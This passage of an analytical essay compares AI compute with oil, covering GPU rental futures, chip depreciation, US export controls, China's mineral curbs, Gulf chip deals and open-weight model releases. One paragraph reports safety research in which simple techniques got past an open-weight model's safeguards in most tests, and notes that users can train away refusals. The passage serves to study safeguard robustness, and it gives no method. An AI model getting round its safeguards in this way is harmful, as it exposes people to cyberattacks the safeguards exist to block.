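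Traders can buy oil, store it and deliver it later, but they can't do this with chip time, because an unused hour is lost. If an H100 costs $2.95 an hour today and the contract for next December trades at $5, a trader can't buy hours now and deliver them in December. The December price depends on what people expect about chip deliveries and demand in December, and today's price is only a clue to that. Yang makes the same point for Chinese investors in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, and mentions a recent study which found that the usual pricing formulas for stored commodities don't apply to compute.

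Futures prices are also loosely linked to the price of the chip itself. Someone could buy an H100 and sell a futures contract for each of the next 36 months to lock in most of three years' rental income. If that income were much more than the chip costs, people would buy chips and sell futures until the gap narrowed. But this only works when chips are for sale, and in a shortage buyers have to wait months for them.

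Compute can't be stored, and electricity mostly isn't either. Power stations generate it as people use it, and batteries hold only a small part of what a grid needs. Electricity futures are still a large and useful market, so the inability to store compute doesn't rule out compute futures. Lack of storage does make prices more erratic, though. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the wholesale price of power stayed for days at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with the usual few tens of dollars.

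GPU time is less extreme because some of the work, such as a lab's experiments, can wait a week, unlike a hospital's lighting. Providers also react differently to shortages. On-demand sellers tend to keep the same price for months while the share of their chips in use changes. In SemiAnalysis' figures, the on-demand price of an H100 stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour from October 2025 to January 2026. In February the chips were sold out.

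This could matter a lot for CME, because Silicon Data's benchmarks track on-demand prices. Between October and March, the one-year contract price rose almost 40%, while SemiAnalysis' composite index, which relies heavily on posted prices, stayed at about $2.80. If Silicon Data's index also stayed flat, a company that renewed its lease at a 40% higher price would have collected almost nothing from its futures.

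### What would count as a barrel

In a 2026 paper on token futures, Xing names obsolescence, standardisation and concentrated supply as obstacles to trading compute. Xing also estimates how long chip factories and data centres take to build.

Standardisation is difficult because a GPU-hour is not one product. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that capacity varies by chip, location and contract terms, and that a hedge can fail to protect a customer if the index doesn't track the capacity they rent. An H100 in a well-connected cluster of 10,000 is worth more to a lab training a large model than the same chip in a single server. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, says that two companies could pay wildly different prices for identical capacity without knowing it. She presents this as a reason to have a benchmark, but it is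 also a reason to doubt that any single benchmark will fit most customers.

Crude oil varies too, but traders can still use a shared benchmark. The North Sea field that gave Brent crude its name ran down long ago, so the benchmark's publishers added oil from neighbouring fields and, in 2023, from Texas. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, a lobby group linked to a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, suggested Brent to the CFTC as an example for compute. But refineries can substitute one light crude for another, and their prices usually differ by a few dollars a barrel.

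Chip generations differ by much more, and the gap keeps widening. If trading had begun as planned, the last listed H100 contract would have covered September 2029. The chip will be about seven years old by then, and Nvidia may have released several newer generations. Oil delivered in 2029 will be much the same as oil today, but there may be little demand for H100-hours. The exchange will therefore have to keep replacing its contracts, and each replacement splits traders between the old contract and the new one.

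Concentrated supply makes the price easier to move. Nvidia designs most AI chips and decides when the next generation arrives, so a single announcement could shift the whole futures market. The indexes can also rest on few observations. The median advertised price in October came from 36 listings by 34 providers. In a sample that small, a provider that had sold futures could profit by cutting its own posted price. Hyperliquid's group proposed the usual remedies, which are market surveillance and limits on how large a position anyone can hold.

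Xing proposes trading a standard unit of model output instead, measured in tokens, so that the contract doesn't depend on any one chip. This helps when chips become obsolete, but models go out of date even faster, and tokens from different models are not interchangeable either.

### Leaving oil in the ground

Storage also gives an owner of oil a choice that an owner of chips doesn't have. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out when the owner of an exhaustible resource should extract it in a competitive market. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $20 to pump, leaving the owner a net price of $50. If she pumps and sells a barrel today and invests the $50 at 5%, she'll have $52.50 in a year. She'll leave the barrel in the ground only if she expects next year's net price to be at least that much.

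Every other owner makes the same calculation. If they all expected more than $52.50, they would all wait, and today's shortage would push today's price up until waiting was no longer better. If they all expected less, they would all pump now, and today's price would fall. The market settles only when owners are indifferent, which means that the net price rises at the rate of interest:

P_t − c = (P_0 − c) × (1 + r)^t

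P_0 is today's price, P_t is the price in t years, c is the cost of pumping a barrel and r is the interest rate. After ten years at 5%, the net price in the example would be about $81, and the oil would sell for about $101.

Real oil prices have never followed Hotelling's rule for long. Discoveries and better drilling keep adding to reserves, and producers rarely have a fixed stock that they expect to use up. Countries also have budgets to meet, so they often pump when the rule implies they should wait. Still, being able to wait gives an owner some power. A country with savings and low costs can leave its oil in the ground and sell it in twenty years.

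An H100 rented non-stop at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600 a year (2.35 × 8,760 hours). An owner who switches it off for a year loses that income and saves only the electricity and some upkeep. She can't sell the missing hours later, however high the price goes, and the chip is a year older. Between late 2023 and October 2025, the price of a one-year contract fell by about a quarter a year. If it fell that fast from $2.35, a chip would earn about 70% of its first six years' income in the first three, so the owner would be giving up the most valuable year the chip had left.

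An owner of compute should therefore rent out every chip as long as the price covers the running costs. Holding chips back would be profitable only if the owner had enough of them to raise the market price by doing so, and no neocloud is that large. In a glut, oil producers can close wells and wait, but competing chip owners will keep cutting prices, which could fall until they barely cover the electricity bill.

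Chip owners can still wait for higher prices, in a sense, by choosing short leases. An owner who signed a one-year contract in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour earned about $14,900 per GPU over the year. Two six-month contracts at the going one-year price, the second signed in the spring at $2.35, would have earned her about $17,700. SemiAnalysis names neoclouds with short contracts among the main winners from the shortage. But a short lease is a bet that prices will rise, and the many owners who signed short leases in 2023 lost money on that bet for two years.

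### Whether old chips really gained value

The rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 is the best evidence against the view that compute loses value as it ages. SemiAnalysis reports that customers were renewing H100 leases at the same price they had agreed two or three years before, and that some renewals ran to 2028. This supports the comparison with oil, since three-year-old chips were still earning as much as when they were new.

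A company's reported profit from renting out GPUs depends on how many years it spreads their cost over. Suppose a GPU and its share of the building cost $36,000, and power and upkeep cost $5,000 a year. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, a company that spreads the cost over six years records $6,000 of depreciation and a profit of about $9,600 a year. If it spreads the cost over three years, annual depreciation is $12,000 and the profit is about $3,600. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, the six-year schedule still shows an annual profit of about $3,900, but the three-year schedule shows a loss of about $2,100. Critics said in 2025 that six years was far too long.

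The critics look wrong so far, at least about how fast prices would fall. In April 2026 the middle one-year price was $2.40, nearly four-fifths of what it had been three years earlier. An old chip could also become more useful, because an H100 can now run much better models than any that existed in 2023, and better software gets more out of it. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so rental prices could rise a long way before customers stopped renting.

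The upper limit from that argument matters only while newer chips are scarce. When customers can get either chip, they won't pay more for an H100 than the same work would cost on a B200. If a B200 does twice as much work and rents for $3.68, an H100 should rent for at most $1.84. SemiAnalysis' figure was $2.82. The difference of about a dollar is probably a scarcity premium, and it should shrink when customers can get all the newer chips they want, which the head of TSMC expected to happen in 2027.

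SemiAnalysis predicted in the spring that prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. The autumn readings of $2.74 and $2.95 are close to the March composite index of about $2.80, which suggests that prices levelled off instead, although the indexes differ. The old H100 chips recovered from a slump and then held their value through the 2026 shortage, but that is well short of the steady appreciation that Hotelling's theory predicts for oil.

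### The shale boom as a guide

American shale drilling may be the better comparison for the neoclouds. From about 2010, hundreds of small companies borrowed heavily to drill wells that produced quickly but often lost about two-thirds of their output in the first year. They had to keep borrowing and drilling to maintain production. The oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and more than a hundred North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

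Neoclouds also borrow to buy assets that lose much of their earning power within a few years, and they all respond to high prices at once. SemiAnalysis describes them rushing to secure hardware before prices rose further, which pushed prices up again. Data centres take several times longer to complete than shale wells, so capacity that companies order during a shortage may arrive after it ends, and the oversupply of compute could be larger than oil's was.

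Long leases protect some neoclouds. In a typical four- or five-year deal, an AI lab commits to a whole cluster, a bank lends against the lease, and the neocloud earns an annual percentage return in the teens, according to SemiAnalysis. Sometimes a cloud giant signs the lease and passes the capacity on to the lab, so the lender doesn't have to worry about the lab's credit. A neocloud with such a lease is more like a landlord than an oil baron, and its main risk is that the tenant won't pay. A large cluster may depend on one lab that is losing money, whereas a shale company could sell its oil to any refinery in the world.

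Demand is the strongest reason to expect a milder bust. World oil consumption grows slowly, so a few million extra barrels a day were enough to crash the price. Demand for compute has been growing so fast that it might absorb a surplus within a year or two. Investors aren't convinced. When SemiAnalysis wrote its report, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius were near their lowest of the previous six to twelve months, even though rental prices were climbing.

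When shale drillers went bankrupt, the oil they hadn't pumped stayed in the ground for someone else to sell. If a bust comes, whoever buys a failed neocloud's chips will get them cheaply but will have only a few years to use them.

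## US chip export controls as an oil weapon

Rental prices determine who gets AI chips only among buyers that governments allow into the market. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Commentators often compare these controls with the Arab oil embargo of 1973, usually assuming that the embargo worked.

### What the 1973 embargo changed

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to win back land it had occupied in 1967. Three things followed that people often lump together, as Licklider (1988) explains in *The Power of Oil*. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Most of them also cut their total exports, and planned to cut another 5% every month, so that the embargoed countries couldn't buy oil from other importers. Meanwhile OPEC, which included non-Arab producers such as Iran and Venezuela, quadrupled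 the price. Only the embargo and the cuts had a political purpose: to make other governments put pressure on Israel.

Arab producers had also tried an embargo during the 1967 war. It largely failed and did the most harm to the producers, who lost revenue, according to Brookings' *The 1967 War and the “oil weapon”*. At the time, the United States could make up for lost supply from spare wells, but by 1973 rising demand had used up that capacity.

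Licklider, a political scientist, examined how the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States responded to the second embargo. The Dutch signed a European statement calling on Israel to end its occupation, but their foreign minister had recommended almost the same policy a year earlier. Japan threatened to "reconsider" its policy towards Israel but never did. Britain didn't change its policy. The United States was already working on a ceasefire when the embargo began, and Licklider thinks it would have acted much the same without the embargo. The only change he thought might be more than rhetoric was European governments' refusal to let American planes use their bases to rearm Israel.

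He explains the failure with a three-step test from the scholar Hakan Wiberg. A sanction has to deny the target the product, the loss has to damage the target's economy, and the damage has to make the government change its policy. The oil weapon failed at the third step. Leaders had made the existing policies themselves, no significant party in any of the five countries attacked its government for mishandling the crisis, and the public threat shifted the debate to whether to give in to foreigners.

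Other scholars disagreed. Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that whoever ruled the oil fields potentially ruled Europe and Japan. All five governments did become more sympathetic to the Palestinians over the following years, but Licklider attributes this mostly to the new wealth of the Arab states, which had become major customers that nobody wanted to offend. He is convincing about the winter of 1973–74. The later years are harder to judge, because the export cuts helped OPEC raise the price of oil, which made the Arab states rich.

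The Arab producers wanted other governments to change a policy, whereas the United States mainly wants China to have less compute. Chip controls can therefore succeed at Wiberg's first two steps even if Beijing never changes its policies. Licklider's finding is more relevant when a government offers to resume supply in return for something.

### Four years of chip rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so officials expected slow links to make training impractical. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as its best chips, the A100 and H100, but had slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the rules' design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce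 Department agency that runs export controls, relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated how far Chinese developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

| Date | American rule | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with fast arithmetic and fast links | Nvidia replaced the A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800 |
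| October 2023 | Tighter limit on arithmetic speed | Nvidia replaced the A800 and H800 with the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | China restricted H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Sales had stalled by March |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese firms | Existing operators have until February 2027 to get one |

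The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, but it had fast memory, which matters most for running a trained model. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 for that work. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban.

The policy reversed in July 2025, when the Trump administration lifted the ban. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump went further and offered to allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The resulting rule, as summarized in the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, required sellers to certify that American buyers had enough chips, send the chips for export to an independent American laboratory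 for testing, and check who would use them, including remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that H200 sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so help it build better frontier models.

A government would not normally take a commission on sales of a chip it believed was too dangerous to sell. The reversals suggest that the administration wanted to hold China back, earn money from it and keep trade talks going at the same time. Oil importers rarely refuse oil, but Beijing put its own limits on the H20 because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that Huawei and others have customers.

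The November 2026 rule concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said in May that suppliers needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Chinese lab could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian or Japanese company owned. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

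Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, while the main stage of training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

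Under the rule, a data-centre operator that keeps its Chinese customers without a licence risks losing access to the next generation of Nvidia hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, because officials see a higher risk that dealers there will pass the chips on to banned buyers. American companies in these countries are exempt if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, which could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

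### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use. It measured them in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
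| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated that China could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the world's total of about 20 million. A colleague working independently got about the same number by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

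Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates China's share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, and the US share at 72%. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is similar, at 9% excluding chips rented abroad.

A low share doesn't prove that the controls are responsible, because Chinese firms might have bought fewer chips even in a free market. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls limit supply, because buyers pay extra for a smuggled chip only if they can't get enough legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes one alleged smuggler who got $103 million for about 2,000 chips that cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, and another who got $230 million for chips that cost $180 million.

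The same report estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with the true number probably between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its researchers started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had found, which added up to almost 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The researchers assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, then made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sold, and combined the two. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody knows.

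Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, hidden inside much larger contracts.

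The controls have had more effect on what China can make. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in many extra steps. Huawei showed in September 2023 that this can work, with a phone whose processor was well beyond the limit American officials had tried to set. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic circuits to make up for its older factories, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip of this kind in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

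### Why a chip embargo works slowly

An oil importer that loses its supplier runs out once its reserves are gone, but chips are a stock that wears out gradually:

K(t+1) = (1 − d) × K(t) + I(t)

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and loses 20% of its compute each year as chips fail or become too old to be worth running. If an embargo stops it from adding any more, it has 80 units after one year and 64 after two, so it can still do most of what it did before.

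Most of the damage comes from other countries' growth. Suppose a rival's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace that Epoch AI estimates for chip sales, from 700 units to 4,375 after two years. The embargoed country's compute falls from 14% of its rival's to 1.5%. Wear explains only a small part of that fall, because the embargoed country would still have 9% as much compute as its rival if the rival's stock had stayed at 700 units. A chip embargo is therefore a powerful weapon during a boom, but it would lose much of its force if the boom ended.

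If the embargo leaks and the country can make or smuggle 30 units a year, its stock rises instead of falling. It moves towards the level at which wear cancels out the new supply, which is I ÷ d, or 150 units. China is in this position. The main questions for American policy are how large China's yearly supply, I, can get, and whether the wear rate, d, is higher for smuggled chips, since Nvidia won't repair them.

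Rented chips are more like oil, because the customer loses access to them as soon as the provider ends the lease. On ChinaTalk's figures, losing every rented chip would immediately cut the compute available to Chinese companies from 100 units to 64, the same drop that two years of wear causes in the example. The actual loss should be smaller, because some operators will get licences, some will stay below the limit and recommendation systems are exempt.

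Early reports suggest that the rule will hurt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Doubling that gap would be a serious setback in such a fast-moving industry. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), by the end of 2026, but one source said that the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, though, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping other companies from distilling their models. These forecasts come from firms that would like the rule dropped but also have reason to reassure investors.

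### China's mineral controls

China has its own version of the oil weapon, and in 2025 it was more effective than the original. China does 80–90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, which are used in chips, lasers and the strong magnets in electric motors. It began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum from late 2024 (Van de Graaf 2025, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*). In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

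China took its strongest measure in April 2025, when it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car makers keep only small stocks of magnets, and in May Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. In June the two governments agreed that China would resume supplies, and the United States lifted limits it had just placed on chip-design software and other goods.

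In October 2025 China went further and required licences even for some products made abroad that contained traces of Chinese rare earths, a method it had copied from American chip controls. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and also suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

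China's mineral restrictions passed all three of Wiberg's steps, unlike the Arab embargo. Factories use magnets continuously, so a shortage stops production within weeks. The American measures China objected to were only weeks or months old, so the government could give them up without much embarrassment. It's hard to say how much minerals contributed to the result, because both governments also wanted lower tariffs.

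The United States has tried to end this dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the country, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries take years to build, but they use much older technology than chip factories do. China's advantage in minerals therefore looks easier to reduce than the American advantage in chips.

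Until then, China's leverage makes American officials more careful. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The administration still announced the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

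### Chips for the Gulf, with conditions

The United States has instead offered chips on conditions to the Gulf states, which have plenty of money and energy but no advanced chip industry.

The first conditions concerned Chinese technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In May 2025, while Trump was visiting the region, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, more than five times as much as Colossus 2. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The UAE also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the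 UAE.

Actual approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips or the equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The approval came as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised a Saudi pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, though few people expect him to reach that figure.

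The United States held most of the leverage. It approved chips in batches, which gave the Gulf states a reason to keep cooperating, and Huawei made too few chips to replace Nvidia. Washington also asked for concessions that mattered fairly little to the Gulf states, such as removing Chinese equipment, and it offered a reward instead of threatening a loss. Neither state had much reason to care who made its servers, which fits Licklider's view that governments rarely give way on matters they think important. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so the United States can still stop new supplies.

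Leicht asked whether the UAE could become an "AI oil state". If American companies own or use four-fifths of the chips, the UAE's income will be closer to a landlord's, earned from land, power and buildings. Its bargaining position may improve as the campus fills, because a government can seize chips on its own territory, or threaten to. But those chips would lose value every year, and Washington could refuse to send replacements. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war with Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

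### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress can make up for a shortage of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model abilities in recent years.

Suppose today's best model takes 100 units of compute to train and a Chinese lab has 10. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the same model will take about 17 units in a year and about 3 in two years, so the lab will be able to train it after about 15 months without buying more chips. Export controls therefore can't keep a country from gaining any particular AI ability for long if its engineers know the latest methods.

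Whether the gap itself closes is a different matter. What counts is roughly compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

E = A × K

If a lab with 100 units of computing capacity and a lab with 10 both use methods that become six times better, they have the equivalent of 600 and 60 units, and the first still has ten times as much. The smaller lab catches up only if its methods improve faster. That can happen when it copies or distils, or when scarcity forces its engineers to be careful. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that it released in November 2026, matches models three or four times larger because of a new design.

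Compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they have to test ideas by training models. A lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many tests, or test an idea at a scale where small experiments are no longer a reliable guide. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Grunewald adds that if a shortage of chips were the best way to drive innovation, universities, which have very few, would be producing more and more of the advances, but they are becoming less relevant.

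John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution made the strongest argument against the controls on this point, as IAPS reports. He expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually, and then to have both large capacity and the efficient methods it developed under the controls. That would be a serious drawback if Chinese labs kept those methods to themselves, but the leading labs have published many of their methods along with their models, so American labs can use them too, on far more chips.

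### Whether controls on chips matter much

In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim argued that people were paying too much attention to chips. If AI advances very fast, he wrote, new factories will open too late to affect the outcome. If it advances gradually, chips will go wherever they are most profitable, just as Russian oil still reaches buyers despite sanctions, and a ban will work like a large tax. He thought the countries that used AI best would gain the most, much as the industrial countries that burned oil ended up, in his view, better off than those that pumped it.

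Grunewald replied that Manheim had mixed up two kinds of control. Limits on chip-making equipment take about five years to affect AI models, because factories have to be built and equipped first, while limits on finished chips take about two years. Controls from 2025 could therefore weaken Chinese models by 2027, which is early enough to matter on all but the fastest forecasts.

Grunewald also disputed the claim that it hardly matters who owns the chips. Leading labs prefer to own clusters or sign exclusive deals with large cloud companies, and export controls prevent Chinese labs from doing either unless they smuggle chips. They could rent computing capacity abroad, but Grunewald thought the United States could cut off most of that supply whenever it chose. Because American labs don't offer their models in China, Chinese companies rely mainly on Chinese models, so a chip shortage at Chinese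 labs affects ordinary users too. Grunewald accepted that oil mattered for growth, but armies in the Second World War also needed it to fight, and he expected AI to have some military importance too.

Manheim still doubted that building factories in the West would matter much, but he had come to think that export controls on chips probably would.

The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Smuggling looks much like Manheim's tax, with buyers paying 25% to 100% more than the normal price. He was also right that Chinese labs would get round the controls by leasing chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips became their largest source of compute. But even with smuggling and leasing, Chinese companies have only about a seventh of the world's compute. In November 2026, the United States also used the power over rented chips that Grunewald had described.

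Some Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports. This fits Manheim's description of a market that moves chips to whoever will pay, except that Chinese labs can no longer bid for large clusters. The deadline for existing operators is mid-February 2027. If Moonshot and Z.ai still release major models on their old schedules later that year, Manheim's original view will look better than his revised one.

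## Open-weight models and how fast abilities spread

Finished models are less like oil than anything else people have called the new oil. Chip controls don't stop anyone from downloading one.

### What a release gives away

Copying a model costs almost nothing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes half a byte to one byte, the file is 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes three to six hours to download at one gigabit a second. Moonshot still has its own copy afterwards. A supertanker takes around three weeks to carry about two million barrels of crude from the Gulf to Japan, and only the buyer can then use the oil.

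The largest models still take a lot of chips to run. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 below. An importer with few chips can therefore have a decent model, but not the best one.

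A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and that users can often reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open models.

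An oil exporter can cut off a buyer by refusing further shipments, but GLM-5.3 will keep working for everyone who has it even if Z.ai never releases another model. The safest time to remove a dangerous ability is therefore before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

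Models also lose value quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index on 23 October 2026, the day it appeared on Moonshot's own service, and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead of it (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model had not got worse, and a business that was happy with it in October could go on using it for the same work. But Moonshot could no longer charge for having nearly the best model, whereas oil produced in October can still be sold at the December price.

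### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Until 2025 the best-known open-weight models were American. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Closed models pulled ahead again that September, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025. DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, and published the training method. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report, that R1 mattered less to customers than to investors, because hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 are different because they can do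 many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Most of the leading open models after R1 were also Chinese. In April 2026 the three best came out within days of each other: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. Kimi K2.6 and the Xiaomi model each scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

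Kimi K3 followed in July, and its release shows why a company might give away a model that cost a great deal to train. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that within three days of the launch, Moonshot had too few chips to meet demand and stopped accepting new subscribers. Once the weights were public, companies with more chips could run K3 for the customers Moonshot had turned away. Moonshot gives up some income this way but gains users it could not have served.

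In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the main releases over time using another index from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
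| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A year earlier, OpenAI's only recent open-weight release was a pair of fairly small models, so American companies are at least trying again.

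Alibaba, one of the Chinese labs known for open models, releases the weights of its smaller Qwen models but usually keeps its largest ones, labeled Max, for paying customers. Qwen has become the default starting point for researchers, as Meta's Llama once was, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max closed that September. It did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can serve its own customers, which Moonshot could not do in July.

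### How large the gap is

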